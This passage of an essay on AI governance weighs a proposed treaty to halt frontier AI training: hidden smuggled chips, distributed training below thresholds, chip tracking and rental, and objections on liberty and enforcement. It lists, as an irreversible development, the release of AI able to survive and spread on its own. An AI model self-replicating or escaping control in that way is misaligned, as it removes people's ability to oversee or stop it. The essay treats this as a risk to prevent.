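Hidden chips are another problem. Smugglers have brought at least 290,000 H100-equivalents into China. One per cent of them, gathered in one place and running at 25% utilisation, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 days. A hundred groups with 16 chips each could do it in 29 days if they trained one model together over the internet without losing speed. This kind of training is slower in practice, but companies and small groups are publishing ways to improve it.

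### Keeping the option of a halt

Governments that don't want such a treaty now might want one later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make it impossible by then, including untracked chips, companies gaining political influence and countries refusing inspections. Barnett classes five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new kinds of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can survive and spread on its own.

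Creating a dangerous model is on the list because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. A few chips can run a copy, so a government would then have to watch small clusters everywhere. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, and that preventing the training would be far easier.

Barnett's recommendations for the present are milder than the treaty. He wants governments to locate existing chips, build location tracking into new ones and require AI companies to report on their models' abilities. He would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from cloud companies. At $2.25 per chip-hour, renting sixteen H100s for 19 months costs the same $500,000 as buying them, so a group with a short project would lose little money by renting.

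He recommends acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. But that uncertainty can justify almost any restriction, including some that turn out to be unnecessary. His measures are easier to defend than an immediate ban because governments could drop most of them later without losing much.

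### Objections on liberty and enforcement

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and expose some secrets to inspectors. It would also create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They accept that governments lack the political will for the treaty today.

The research limits would be the hardest part to reconcile with a free society, because officials would have to decide which ideas people may work on. Much of the useful work on efficient AI is also work on more capable AI. In the United States, the limits would face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

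Secrecy rules can also fail once enough people know the idea. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Building the bomb still took rare materials and a large industry, whereas someone who learned an efficient enough AI method might need only a few chips.

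Supporters of the treaty can answer that hobbyists and most university projects would stay below 10²² FLOP and need no permission. Barnett also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But there were few missile sites to inspect, whereas sixteen chips fit in an ordinary office. Some countries might refuse to join, and Barnett accepts that stopping them could require military force in extreme cases.

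Moving small groups onto rented chips also has a political drawback. Five large companies own most of the world's AI compute, and several of them build frontier models or invest in companies that do. If small groups could no longer buy chips, these companies could monitor their smallest competitors' work and cut off their access to compute.
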